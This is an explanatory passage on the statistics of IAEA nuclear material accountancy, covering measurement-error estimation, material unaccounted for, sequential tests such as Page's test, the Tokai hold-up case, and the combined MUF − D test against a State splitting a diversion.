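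The effect of shared measurement error depends on the size of the defects. Bevill and colleagues also multiply non-detection probabilities across strata, and in their enrichment plant example the lowest combined detection probability is 11.2%. In that case the State gets about four-fifths of the diverted material by almost emptying one cylinder of enriched uranium. Any instrument would detect a defect that large, so the detection probability in that stratum is the chance of selecting the cylinder, 44 in 500 or 8.8%. Shared measurement error would hardly change that figure. It matters much more when a State spreads small removals over many items and inspectors measure them all with one instrument.

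### Estimating the errors from past inspections

All these probabilities depend on the standard deviations, which the IAEA has to estimate. It does so mainly from past paired measurements, in which the operator and the inspector each measured the same item. The IAEA calls these estimates performance values. It derives them for each facility, stratum and measurement method, and divides them into random and systematic parts for both the operator and the inspector.

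The scatter of the differences within one inspection period indicates the random error. Changes in the average difference from one period to the next indicate the systematic error. Dividing the error between operator and inspector is harder, because nobody knows the items' true contents.

Statisticians solve this with a method that Frank Grubbs published in 1948. If one drum holds more uranium than another, both parties' figures should show it, but their measurement errors should be unrelated. The covariance, which measures how much the two sets of figures vary together, therefore estimates the true variation among the drums. In the simplest version, subtracting the covariance from the variance of the inspector's figures within a period gives an estimate of the variance of the inspector's random error.

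The method can give impossible results when there are few measurements. Burr and colleagues show real data for drums of uranium oxide powder, with four pairs of measurements from each of three inspection periods. In two of the periods, drums with higher operator values tended to have lower inspector values. For those periods, the method gives a negative variance for the drums' true contents.

Burr and colleagues also ran at least 100,000 simulations to see how such errors affect planning. In one example, inspectors needed a sample of 22 items for a pooled test to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a 5% false alarm probability. When the simulated inspectors estimated their errors from two past periods with two pairs each, their calculated sample size was typically wrong by about 13 items. With five periods of 100 pairs each, which Burr and colleagues considered unrealistically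 many, it was still typically wrong by about six. One reason is that every measurement in a period shares the same systematic error, so five periods provide only five observations of it.

An estimate of measurement error that is too low causes false alarms, and one that is too high raises the alarm threshold, so larger removals go undetected. In principle, an operator could exploit this by measuring carelessly for years before a diversion, because the larger past differences would make a later shortage look normal.

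### Testing a whole stratum for small removals

Item-by-item tests are poorly suited to detecting bias defects because they ignore any pattern among readings that pass. In a 2023 study, Krieger and colleagues analysed sampling plans that add a test of the stratum's D statistic. This statistic is the average operator–inspector difference in the sample multiplied by the number of items in the stratum. They describe it as better than item-by-item tests at detecting bias defects, and they examined whether adding it would allow smaller samples. *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* considered both this combination and a plan that replaces the item tests with the D test.

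The example with 2% missing from every container shows what the extra test can contribute. The stratum should hold 400 kg, so the 0.54% error of the average corresponds to about 2.2 kg, and three standard deviations are about 6.5 kg. Calculated with the shared systematic error included, the detection probabilities for the 8 kg diversion are:

| Test on the 25 measured containers | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
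|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item, threshold of three standard deviations | about 3% | 80% |
| Stratum difference, threshold of three standard deviations | 0.13% | 76% |
| Both of these tests together | about 3% | 86% |
| Stratum difference alone, with a lower threshold | about 3% | 97% |

At the usual threshold, the stratum test looks slightly weaker than the item tests, but it also causes far fewer false alarms. At the same false alarm probability, the stratum test is clearly better against this diversion. Using both at the usual threshold gives a detection probability of 86%. The product rule would give 95%, which is too high because both tests use the same 25 readings, so an instrument that reads high makes both more likely to miss the diversion.

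The advantage disappears when the measurements are poor. Burr and colleagues simulated a stratum of 200 items of 15 kg each, with 8 kg missing from each of ten items. Inspectors measured 30 items, and both the operator's and the inspector's figures had random errors of 10% and systematic errors of 5%. Burr and colleagues report a detection probability of 0.65 for the D test and 0.27 for the item tests, but then state that the D test did worse. A recalculation from the same parameters indicates that the two figures are swapped.

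The paper also reports cases with more falsified items. With 40, the detection probability is 0.06 for the item tests and 0.14 for the D test. The D test's alarm threshold in this example was only one standard deviation, which gives a false alarm probability of about 16% when nothing is missing, so its higher detection probability does not show that it is the better test. At three standard deviations, the D test would detect the original 80 kg loss less than 1% of the time, because the loss is 2.7% of the stratum, while the average of the 30 differences has a standard deviation of about 7.5%.

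## Material unaccounted for

The item checks and the D statistic compare declared contents with measured contents, so they reveal a diversion only if the State has falsified a record. In a plant that processes powders or liquids, a State may be able to take material without falsifying anything, by letting the accounts show the loss and hoping that it looks like measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into material unaccounted for (MUF). MUF is the difference between the amount that should be present according to the books and the amount found at a physical inventory.

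### The material balance

An operator calculates MUF for a material balance area, a part of a plant where it can measure both the stock and everything that enters or leaves. At the end of each period, the calculation is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory at the end of the period (PE). The book inventory is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period (PB) plus all increases (X) minus all decreases (Y). Suppose an area starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 690 kg. The book inventory is then 60 kg. If the operator finds 57.5 kg, MUF is 2.5 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

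In a store of fuel assemblies or sealed containers, MUF should be zero, and any other value points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. In plants that handle material in bulk, the IAEA expects MUF to differ from zero even when nobody has taken anything. A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium. The operator may estimate the incoming plutonium from the volume of liquid in a tank and the concentration in a small sample, and the outgoing plutonium by weighing and analysing powder. The two estimates will rarely agree exactly.

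Some material also remains in pipes, filters and other equipment after a shutdown. The IAEA calls this hold-up. Operators mostly estimate it with models of the particular equipment, and these estimates are less certain than ordinary accountancy measurements. Other material leaves in waste, which is also hard to measure.

### How measurement errors combine

MUF is a combination of four measured amounts. If their errors are independent, the variances add, even for the amounts that the equation subtracts:

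σ(MUF)² = σ(PB)² + σ(X)² + σ(Y)² + σ(PE)²

Each of the four amounts is itself a total of many measurements, so systematic errors usually matter more than random ones. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, with these illustrative errors:

| Component | Random error | Systematic error | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts: 200 batches of 40 kg | 1% | 0.5% | 40.4 kg |
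| Shipments: 4,000 cans of 2 kg | 0.5% | 0.3% | 24.0 kg |
| Two inventories, 5 kg error in each | – | – | 7.1 kg |
| MUF | – | – | 47.5 kg |

For the receipts, the random error is 0.4 kg per batch, or 0.4 × √200 = 5.7 kg over the year. The systematic error is only 0.2 kg per batch, but it adds up to 200 × 0.2 = 40 kg. If inspectors wrongly treated all the batch and can errors as independent, they would calculate σ(MUF) as 9.5 kg instead of 47.5 kg.

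Shared errors can also cancel. If the operator measured receipts and shipments with the same instrument, and it read 0.5% high for both, the two errors of 40 kg would cancel in X − Y. Little of the error cancels this way at reprocessing plants, because the plutonium arrives in dissolved fuel and leaves in a different form, so the operator needs different methods to measure it.

Burr and colleagues expect MUF values to be roughly normally distributed, partly because each balance combines so many measurements. They write that experience at plants supports this.

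### Testing for a loss

Inspectors test whether MUF is larger than measurement error can plausibly explain. In a one-sided test, which looks only for losses, they raise an alarm if:

MUF > z₁₋α × σ

Here σ is short for σ(MUF), and z₁₋α is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability α. For a 5% false alarm probability, it is 1.645. If the State has taken an amount M, MUF values centre on M instead of zero. The detection probability is therefore:

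P = Φ(M/σ − z₁₋α)

The answer depends on the ratio of the loss to the measurement error.

In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA listed the uncertainty it expects when different types of plant close a balance. For plutonium reprocessing, the standard deviation is 1% of throughput. The 2022 edition keeps this figure and traces it to operating experience in the 1970s. With 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, σ is 80 kg and the alarm threshold at a 5% false alarm probability is about 132 kg. For a loss of 8 kg, the detection probability is:

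Φ(8/80 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.545) ≈ 0.06

This 6% is barely higher than the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. For a 90% detection probability, the loss would have to be about 234 kg, or 29 SQs. The plant with the errors in the table does better than the IAEA's standard, but its σ of 47.5 kg gives a detection probability of only 7%. The incorrect figure of 9.5 kg would have given 21%.

A balance with a smaller throughput is much easier to check. At the same 1% uncertainty and 5% false alarm probability, the results are:

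| Plutonium processed in the balance period | σ(MUF) | Probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1 kg | almost 100% |
| 250 kg | 2.5 kg | 94% |
| 500 kg | 5 kg | 48% |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 20% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% |

To detect 8 kg with 95% probability, σ must be no more than about 2.4 kg. For the 8-tonne plant, that would be 0.03% of a year's throughput.

The same difficulty can arise at uranium plants, although the SQ for low enriched uranium is larger and the expected errors are smaller. The IAEA's standard for these errors is 0.3% at uranium fuel fabrication plants. A plant that processes 400 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment handles 16,000 kg of uranium-235, so σ is 48 kg. Its annual balance would detect a loss of 75 kg, one SQ, with a probability of about 47%.

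All these figures assume that the State has not falsified the rest of its accounts. A State that has taken 8 kg of plutonium could overstate the plutonium in its waste by 8 kg, which would return the expected MUF to zero. The IAEA calls such entries MUF tuners when inspectors have not verified them. Examples include discards, transfers to waste, nuclear losses and corrections to earlier declarations. The IAEA also compares σ(MUF) with international standards, which can reveal unusually poor measurements.

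### Why successive balances are correlated

One period's ending inventory is the next period's beginning inventory. Suppose the operator measures it 3 kg too high. The first period's MUF is then 3 kg too low, because the extra 3 kg is counted as material on hand, and the next period's MUF is 3 kg too high, because the books start with material that was never there.

Write I₀, I₁ and I₂ for the three inventories at the start, middle and end of two periods, and T₁ and T₂ for the net transfers into the area. The two balances are:

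MUF₁ = I₀ + T₁ − I₁

MUF₂ = I₁ + T₂ − I₂

If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kg for each inventory and 2 kg for each net transfer, and all five errors are independent, each MUF has a variance of 3² + 2² + 3² = 22 kg² and a standard deviation of 4.7 kg. The error in I₁, which both balances share, enters them with opposite signs, so their covariance is −9 kg² and their correlation is −9/22, or −0.41.

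When inspectors add the two balances, I₁ disappears:

MUF₁ + MUF₂ = I₀ + T₁ + T₂ − I₂

The variance of the sum is 9 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 26, and its standard deviation is 5.1 kg. If the two MUF values had been independent, the variance would have been 44 and the standard deviation 6.6 kg.

Wrongly assuming independence would weaken the test in this case. At a 5% false alarm probability, the correct threshold for the sum is 8.4 kg, which gives a 47% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. Inspectors who assumed independence would calculate a standard deviation of 6.6 kg and set the threshold at 10.9 kg. This would reduce the false alarm probability to 1.6% and the detection probability to 28%.

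The MUFs of neighbouring areas of a plant are correlated for the same reason. If one measurement records the plutonium moving from area A to area B, an error in it raises one area's MUF and lowers the other's, so the error cancels when inspectors combine the areas.

A calibration error that lasts for both periods has the opposite effect on the correlation. If the same 2 kg error affects both net transfers, the covariance rises from −9 to −5, and the standard deviation of the sum increases from 5.1 kg to 5.8 kg. Before combining the balances, inspectors therefore need to know which errors the periods share and whether each error has the same sign in both.

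### Cumulative MUF

The sum of MUF values over several periods is the cumulative MUF. The IAEA examines it along with trends in the individual values, because a State may take small amounts over a long time, known as protracted diversion, instead of taking everything at once. In the two-period example, inspectors could either test each balance separately at a 5% false alarm probability, or test only the sum at 10%. Both methods have a total false alarm probability of about 10%, but their detection probabilities differ:

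| How the State takes 8 kg | Separate tests, at least one alarm | Test of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first period | 56% | 61% |
| 4 kg in each period | 41% | 61% |

The one advantage of the separate tests is that they can detect a loss sooner. If the State takes all 8 kg in the first period, the first test has a 52% chance of detecting the loss as soon as that period ends. The test of the sum can't raise an alarm until the second period is over.

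The advantage of early testing grows with the number of periods. Over twelve months with the same errors, the cumulative MUF has a variance of 2 × 9 + 12 × 4 = 66 and a standard deviation of 8.1 kg. At a 5% false alarm probability, a test of the cumulative MUF has a 25% chance of detecting a total loss of 8 kg, no matter how the State spreads the loss over the year. A test of a single month would have a 52% chance of detecting the same loss if the State took all 8 kg in that month.

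If one calibration error affects the transfers in all twelve months, the standard deviation of the cumulative MUF is √(2 × 9 + 24²), or about 24 kg, and the detection probability falls to 9%. The inventory errors still cancel between periods, but the transfer errors add up over the year.

No other test can guarantee a higher detection probability against a State that chooses its timing well. Let the list m contain the amount taken in each month, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which contains the variances of the monthly balances and the covariances between them. If inspectors knew m, their best possible test would have a detection probability of Φ(d − z₁₋α), with:

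d² = mᵀΣ⁻¹m

For a fixed total M, the State's best strategy is the pattern that minimizes d. The minimum is M divided by the standard deviation of the cumulative MUF, the same ratio as in the cumulative test. Even the best test for this pattern would therefore detect it only 25% of the time in the twelve-month example. In this pattern, the State would take about 1.6 kg in each of the first and last months and 0.5 kg in each of the ten months between.

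### Independent residuals and Page's test

Inspectors who want to test after every period can first remove the correlation. They use the earlier balances to predict the next MUF, then subtract the prediction. What remains is called a residual. In the two-period example, the residuals are:

R₁ = MUF₁

R₂ = MUF₂ + (9/22) × MUF₁

If MUF₁ is high, the operator may have measured the middle inventory too low, in which case MUF₂ should be low. If MUF₂ is near zero instead, a real loss becomes a more likely explanation, and R₂ is positive. After a loss of 8 kg in the first period only, R₂ is expected to be about 3.3 kg. The standard deviation of R₂ is 4.3 kg, compared with 4.7 kg for MUF₂, because MUF₁ already gives some information about the error in the middle inventory.

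If the errors are normally distributed, the residuals are independent for any given set of losses, so inspectors can multiply the probabilities that separate residual tests will miss those losses. The calculation that makes the residuals independent uses the covariances, and if these are wrong, the residuals will not be independent. For example, leaving out a calibration error that lasts all year would make the residuals look independent when they are not.

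Page's test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, accumulates evidence from one residual to the next. First, inspectors divide each residual by its standard deviation to obtain r. They then update a running score S:

S = max(0, previous S + r − k)

They raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each time stops ordinary measurement error from building up in S, and the lower limit of zero stops a long series of apparent gains from hiding a later loss.

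Suppose k = 0.5, h = 4, and six successive values of r are 1.2, 0.9, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.3. None exceeds the usual threshold of 1.645. The running score is 0.7, 1.1, 2.1, 2.7, 3.6 and then 4.4, which exceeds h, so the test raises an alarm after the sixth balance.

With these settings and independent residuals, false alarms occur on average about once every 340 balances, or every 28 years if the plant closes its accounts monthly. If a continuing loss raises every residual by one standard deviation, an alarm occurs after about eight balances on average.

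Smaller losses take much longer to detect. In the twelve-month example without a shared calibration error, taking 8 kg a year in equal monthly amounts raises the residuals by about a third of a standard deviation. An alarm then takes about 50 months on average, by which time the State has taken more than 30 kg. Yearly tests of the cumulative MUF, with a 25% chance of detection each time, would also take about four years on average.

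Changing k and h can make Page's test more sensitive to one kind of diversion but less sensitive to another. A larger k suits sudden losses, while a smaller one suits slow losses. Inspectors can use several tests together, but they all rely on the same balances, so the product rule does not apply to their combined detection probability.

### Closing the balance more often

Near-real-time accountancy uses frequent balances instead of waiting for the yearly inventory. Plants with a large throughput close a balance about every 10 to 30 days, according to Burr and colleagues. The operator records the nuclear material in each item, the changes and the measurement uncertainties, and promptly gives the IAEA access to the data. Where the operator can't measure material inside running equipment, it has to estimate the amount and the uncertainty by a documented method.

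Suppose the 8-tonne plant has a transfer error equal to 1% of the plutonium it processes in each balance period, and an error of 3 kg in each inventory. Taking all 8 kg within one period gives these detection probabilities for that period's balance:

| Balance period | σ(MUF) | 5% false alarm probability per balance | Threshold of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 80 kg | 6% | 0.2% |
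| One month | 7.9 kg | 26% | 2% |
| Ten days | 4.8 kg | 51% | 9% |

Shorter periods help against a sudden loss, but testing 36 balances a year at 5% each would produce nearly two false alarms a year on average. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts this to about one in 20 years, the same rate as one yearly test at 5%. The detection probability for a ten-day balance is then 9%, only slightly higher than the 6% for a yearly balance.

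The inventory error also limits the improvement. Even with no transfer error, two inventories with errors of 3 kg each would limit the detection probability to about 60% at a 5% false alarm probability. Inventories taken while a plant is running may have considerably larger errors. With errors of 10 kg each, the ten-day balance would detect the loss only 14% of the time.

Frequent balances are less effective at detecting a protracted diversion, because the State takes only about 0.2 kg in each ten-day period. If one calibration error lasts all year, the cumulative transfer error returns to 80 kg by the end of the year and the detection probability returns to 6%. If the transfer errors were independent from one period to the next, the cumulative σ would be 14 kg and the detection probability about 14%. Recalibrating with independent standards can therefore improve detection of a protracted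 diversion more than closing the accounts more often.

### Plutonium in the equipment at Tokai

Hold-up complicated the material balance at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, Japan. The plant made mixed oxide fuel, and some of the powder settled in its gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures where workers handle plutonium. In 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a research and advocacy group in Washington, publicised a discrepancy of about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine SQs. The operator and the IAEA said the plutonium had built up in the equipment and remained under safeguards. The operator later cleaned out equipment to recover material.

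The amount of plutonium was still uncertain even though its location was known. If a hold-up estimate of 70 kg had a standard deviation of 10%, for example, it would contribute 7 kg to σ(MUF). Even if every other measurement were perfect, a test with a 5% false alarm probability would have only a 31% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

Unmeasured hold-up can also look like a diversion. If 1 kg a month settles in the equipment and the operator does not include it in the inventory, MUF rises by 1 kg a month, as it would if someone were stealing that amount. Page's test could raise an alarm but couldn't distinguish the two explanations. This is one reason the IAEA wants operators to declare hold-up and to reduce it as far as possible before a physical inventory. Some hold-up, such as material plated onto fixed pipes, may be recoverable only when the plant is dismantled.

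### Can accountancy protect large plants?

In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined IAEA safeguards at bulk-handling plants. According to a later paper, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, he showed that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plutonium plants. The later paper also warned the IAEA against neglecting basic accountancy at declared plants in favor of wider safeguards reforms.

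Cochran made a similar argument in 2005. He put the unexplained difference in a reprocessing plant's accounts at 0.5–1% of the fuel it processes. A pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, so the difference would be 4–8 kg a year, or half to one SQ. Some commercial plants are ten times larger. He concluded that a State could divert one SQ without detection in about a month from a large plant, or in a year from a pilot plant.

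The basic criticism is sound, but "without detection" is too strong for the pilot plant. If Cochran's 0.5–1% is the standard deviation, a yearly balance there would have a 26–64% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg at a 5% false alarm probability. At a plant ten times larger, the chance would be only 6–7%. If a State took 8 kg from the larger plant every month, the loss over the year would be 96 kg, and the chance of detecting it would be 33–78%. Accountancy may therefore deter large or repeated diversions even where it can't reliably detect the loss of the first SQ.

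Defenders of the system reply that accountancy was always meant to be used with other measures. The IAEA describes containment and surveillance as a complement to it. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the agency can also inspect continuously, which may include watching important operations and recording data in real time. Inspectors who see where the material goes don't have to rely on MUF to reveal every loss, and a State that wants to remove plutonium has to evade the cameras and monitors as well as hide the loss in the accounts.

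This answers the claim that a diversion is undetectable if the accounts cannot reveal the loss, but it does not show that the whole system meets the 90% goal. If accountancy detects 6% of diversions, the other measures together must detect about 89% to reach 90%, even if they miss diversions independently of the accounts. The difficulty of calculating a detection probability for cameras and seals therefore matters most at these plants.

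## Combining the accountancy and inspection tests

A State that diverts material into MUF keeps true records. If it instead overstates the plutonium in its waste, MUF stays near zero, but inspectors who measure the waste will find less than the operator declared. Safeguards specialists call this use of false records "diversion into D" because the loss appears in the D statistic, which is calculated here for the whole balance rather than for one stratum.

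A State can also split the loss between MUF and D so that each is too small to cause an alarm. Inspectors therefore need to know the probability that the two tests together detect the loss. The product rule does not give this probability, because MUF and D both contain the operator's measurement errors, so they are not independent.

### Splitting a loss between MUF and D

For a whole material balance, inspectors combine the operator–inspector differences into D using the same signs as the MUF equation, adding those for the beginning inventory and receipts and subtracting those for shipments and the ending inventory. A false entry that hides a loss makes D negative. Subtracting D from MUF therefore adds the hidden loss back and gives the inspectors' own estimate of the missing material, MUF − D.

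The IAEA's 1982 manual illustrates this with an area that starts with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should end with 700. A State secretly removes 100 units. If measurements are perfect and inspectors check everything, the results are:

| What the State records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures, with an ending inventory of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A false ending inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
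| Shipments overstated by 20 and ending inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Beginning inventory understated by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Beginning inventory understated by 100 and ending inventory by 40 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

In the last strategy, the State understates the ending inventory to create an excuse, even though this makes the apparent loss larger. If inspectors find that both inventories contain more than the operator declared, the operator can blame an instrument that always reads low.

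MUF − D is 100 in every case, but only because inspectors had access to all the material. Suppose the State removed the 100 units before the first inspection and declared a beginning inventory of 900. Every later figure would match what inspectors found. To detect the removal, inspectors would need evidence from outside the area, such as another plant's record of what it had shipped there.

### How the operator's errors cancel

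Suppose that inspectors measure every item. Let L be the true loss and F the part that the State hides with false records. Let e be the total effect of the operator's measurement errors on the balance, and f the effect of the inspectors' errors. Then:

MUF = L − F + e

D = −F + e − f

MUF − D = L + f

Both the falsification and the operator's errors cancel, which leaves the true loss and the inspectors' errors. If the two parties' errors are independent, Var(MUF) = Var(e) and Var(D) = Var(e) + Var(f). The variance of the inspectors' estimate is therefore:

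Var(MUF − D) = Var(f) = Var(D) − Var(MUF)

Var(MUF − D) equals Var(D) − Var(MUF) because e appears in both MUF and D, which makes their covariance equal to Var(MUF). If MUF and D were independent, Var(MUF − D) would be the sum of their variances.

The formula also holds when inspectors measure only a random sample. If a store has 200 containers and the operator's random error is 0.02 kg per container, these errors contribute 200 × 0.02² = 0.08 kg² to Var(MUF). If inspectors measure 25 containers and multiply the average difference by 200, the operator's errors contribute 200² × 0.02²/25 = 0.64 kg² to Var(D). The errors no longer cancel completely in MUF − D, because the sample contains only 25 of the 200. They contribute 0.56 kg² to its variance, which is still the difference 0.64 − 0.08.

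The two parties can also share an error. If both use the same technique to take samples of a powder, and it tends to collect the richer grains, both will overestimate the plutonium. The error disappears from D because the parties agree, but it remains in MUF. With V₀ as the variance of such shared errors in MUF, the IAEA manual gives the general formula:

Var(MUF − D) = Var(D) − Var(MUF) + 2V₀

The same correction applies if inspectors skip a stratum. Its operator errors enter MUF but not D, so V₀ has to include their variance.

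The manual applies the formula to its two model plants:

| | Uranium fuel plant | Mixed oxide fuel plant |
|---|---|---|
| Var(MUF) | 45,010 kg² | 10.73 kg² |
| Var(D) | 85,993 kg² | 27.30 kg² |
| V₀ | 0 | 2.23 kg² |
| Var(MUF − D) | 40,983 kg² | 21.04 kg² |
| Standard deviation of MUF − D | 202 kg | 4.6 kg |
| Correlation between MUF and D | 0.72 | 0.50 |

If inspectors ignored the shared errors at the mixed oxide plant, they would calculate a standard deviation of 4.1 kg instead of 4.6 kg. They would then set the alarm threshold too low, and a test planned for a 5% false alarm probability would actually have one of about 7%.

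### Two separate tests or one combined test

Suppose that σ(MUF) is 3 kg, σ(D) is 5 kg, and the operator and inspectors share no errors. The variance of MUF − D is 25 − 9 = 16 kg², so its standard deviation is 4 kg. At a 5% false alarm probability, the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6 kg. If the State takes 12 kg, the detection probability is:

Φ(12/4 − 1.645) = Φ(1.355) ≈ 0.91

Inspectors could instead test MUF and D separately, with a 2.5% false alarm probability for each. The thresholds would be 5.9 kg for MUF and −9.8 kg for D. If the State leaves 4 kg in MUF and hides 8 kg with false records, the two detection probabilities are:

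MUF test: Φ(4/3 − 1.96) ≈ 0.27

D test: Φ(8/5 − 1.96) ≈ 0.36

If the two tests were independent, they would together detect the diversion with a probability of 1 − 0.73 × 0.64, or about 0.53. Even if they are dependent, their combined probability cannot exceed the sum of their individual probabilities, which is 0.62 when calculated from the unrounded values. The single test of MUF − D is therefore more likely to detect the diversion than any pair of tests with these individual probabilities.

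The actual detection probability for the separate tests is about 0.60. Their dependence raises it, because an operator error that weakens one test strengthens the other. Suppose the operator's errors happen to lower MUF by 3 kg. The expected MUF is then only 1 kg, so the MUF test will probably miss the loss. But the same errors move the expected value of D from −8 kg to −11 kg, which is beyond its alarm threshold.

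MUF and D have a correlation of 0.6 in this example, but a high MUF or a low D causes an alarm. The combined detection probability therefore depends on the correlation between MUF and −D, which is −0.6. If it were +0.6, the two tests would tend to miss the same diversions, and their combined detection probability would be only about 0.45. Tests that reuse the same readings to look for the same kind of falsification, such as the item tests and the stratum test on the same 25 containers, are usually positively dependent in this way.

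The State's choice of split has a large effect on the separate tests but none on the MUF − D test:

| Left in MUF | Hidden by false records | Separate tests, if independent | Separate tests, actual | Test of MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg | 0 kg | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 8 kg | 4 kg | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 4 kg | 8 kg | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 3 kg | 9 kg | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 0 kg | 12 kg | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

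The separate tests are better when the State keeps true records, because the operator's figures are then more accurate than the inspectors' estimate, and correcting those figures only adds error. But a State that knows about the separate tests can split the loss and reduce its chance of detection to about 59%.

The split works because each test leaves out the evidence in the other statistic. In the IAEA manual's example for the mixed oxide plant, MUF is 4.2 kg and D is −3.6 kg. At a 5% false alarm probability for each test, the thresholds are 5.4 kg for MUF and −8.6 kg for D, so neither causes an alarm. But MUF − D is 7.8 kg, which exceeds its threshold of 7.5 kg.

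The combined result still leaves the size of the loss very uncertain. The manual's 90% confidence interval is 0.3 to 15.4 kg, from almost nothing to nearly two SQs. Inspectors would have reason to investigate, but they could not conclude that the State had taken enough plutonium for a weapon.

### The game-theoretic argument for MUF − D

No test that gives MUF and D different weights can guarantee a higher detection probability. The game-theoretic argument is the same as for cumulative MUF, except that the State now divides the loss between two statistics instead of among twelve months.

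Suppose that inspectors knew the split and could use the best possible test against it. With the same errors and a 12 kg loss, they would achieve these detection probabilities at a 5% false alarm probability:

- almost 100% if the State left all 12 kg in MUF
- 95% if it left 4 kg in MUF and hid 8 kg with false records
- 91% if it hid all 12 kg with false records

The State's best strategy is therefore to falsify records for the whole amount. The best test against this strategy is the MUF − D test, which gives MUF and −D equal weight. It has a 91% chance of detecting the loss regardless of the split, and if the State falsifies everything, no test with the same false alarm probability can do better.

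MUF is useful even when the records are false. If the State has falsified its records to hide the whole loss, MUF contains only the operator's measurement error. Inspectors can use it to remove that error from D.

If the two parties share some errors, the State's best strategy is to leave a small part of the loss in MUF, where the inspectors' measurements cannot correct the shared error. With the mixed oxide plant's variances, that part is about 11% of the loss.

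The IAEA manual credits Rudolf Avenhaus and H. Frick with showing in 1979 that the advantage of MUF − D is general. The advantage holds when the State uses its best strategy, as the table of splits illustrates. The manual notes that inspectors may do better with the other tests if the State chooses badly.

The argument assumes that falsification changes the average of D but not its scatter. A State might falsify different items by different amounts, which would make D depend more on which items inspectors sample. The manual allows for this by increasing the random variance of D by up to a factor of four. At the uranium fuel plant, the MUF − D test then has an 84% chance of detecting a loss of 900 kg if the State hides 400 kg with small falsifications and leaves 500 kg in MUF. If the State hides only 100 kg and leaves 800 kg in MUF, the chance is 89%. The split therefore still affects the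 chance of detection, but much less than it does in the separate tests.

### Adding the item checks

Besides leaving material in MUF and making small falsifications, the State can empty a few containers or take large parts of their contents. MUF − D is a poor test for this, because D does not change if the sample contains none of those containers. Inspectors rely instead on the simple and accurate item checks in each stratum.

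To find the overall detection probability, the IAEA divides the goal amount M into shares. Let s be the share that the State hides with large and medium falsifications. If every sampling plan uses the same β, the item checks all miss with a probability of β^s. The State leaves the remaining share, 1 − s, in MUF or hides it with small falsifications, and the MUF − D test misses this part with probability Q(1 − s). The probability that everything misses is:

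β^s × Q(1 − s)

The manual multiplies these probabilities because it treats the item checks and the MUF − D test as independent. This is reasonable for large defects, because whether the item checks miss them depends mainly on which containers inspectors draw, while a miss by the MUF − D test depends mainly on measurement errors. If the sample contains none of the emptied containers, they have no effect on D, so only the rest of the loss can affect the MUF − D test.

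The independence assumption is weaker for medium defects, because inspectors look for them with the same accurate instruments that supply the readings for D. One instrument error could therefore hide the loss from both tests. The manual avoids this problem by again assuming that instruments have a sharp identification limit, and by assuming that item checks cause no false alarms. Measurement error then does not affect the item checks, so it cannot be a source of error common to them and MUF − D.

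For the uranium fuel plant, the manual sets the goal at 1,500 kg of uranium, β at 0.05 and the false alarm probability of the MUF − D test at 5%. Some of the splits it considers are:

| Hidden by large and medium falsifications | Left in MUF or hidden by small falsifications | Item checks miss | MUF − D test misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 1,500 kg | 100% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 450 kg | 1,050 kg | 41% | 13% | 5.4% |
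| 1,050 kg | 450 kg | 12% | 57% | 7.0% |
| 1,500 kg | 0 kg | 5% | 95% | 4.8% |

The State's best choice is to hide 1,050 kg with large and medium falsifications and leave 450 kg in material unaccounted for (MUF). The overall detection probability is then 93%, slightly below the planned 95%, even though the tests have at least a 95% chance of detecting a diversion that uses only one of the two methods.

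The mixed oxide plant gives a much worse result. With a goal of 8 kg of plutonium, β = 0.2 and a false alarm probability of 2.5%, the State's best strategy is to hide the whole diversion in MUF. Item checks cannot detect this, and the MUF − D test detects it only 41% of the time. Checking more containers would not raise that worst-case probability. By the manual's calculations, inspectors could let β rise to 0.34, and so check fewer containers, without lowering it. Only more accurate measurements could raise it, mainly by reducing the systematic errors.

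### Using D and MUF as separate tests

The manual also calculates the overall probability for inspectors who use item checks and then test D and MUF separately. It still multiplies by β^s for the item checks. Because D and MUF are correlated, it uses the bivariate normal distribution to find the probability that both stay below their thresholds, rather than multiplying the two tests' non-detection probabilities. The manual warns that ignoring the correlation can lead to "totally erroneous conclusions".

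Suppose a State diverts 1,500 kg from the uranium plant, hiding 375 kg with large and medium falsifications and 750 kg with small ones, and leaving 375 kg in MUF. The manual gives a non-detection probability of 9.5%. Multiplying as if the D and MUF tests were independent would give 12.6%. Inspectors who did this would underestimate their detection probability, because the correlation between the tests again raises it.

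Inspectors also have to divide the permitted false alarms between the two tests. Giving each test the same false alarm probability is simple but not necessarily best. The manual uses a minimax method from Avenhaus and R. Beedgen, in which inspectors choose the thresholds that minimise the State's greatest chance of escaping detection. For the uranium plant, this gives false alarm probabilities of 3.5% for D and 2.1% for MUF.

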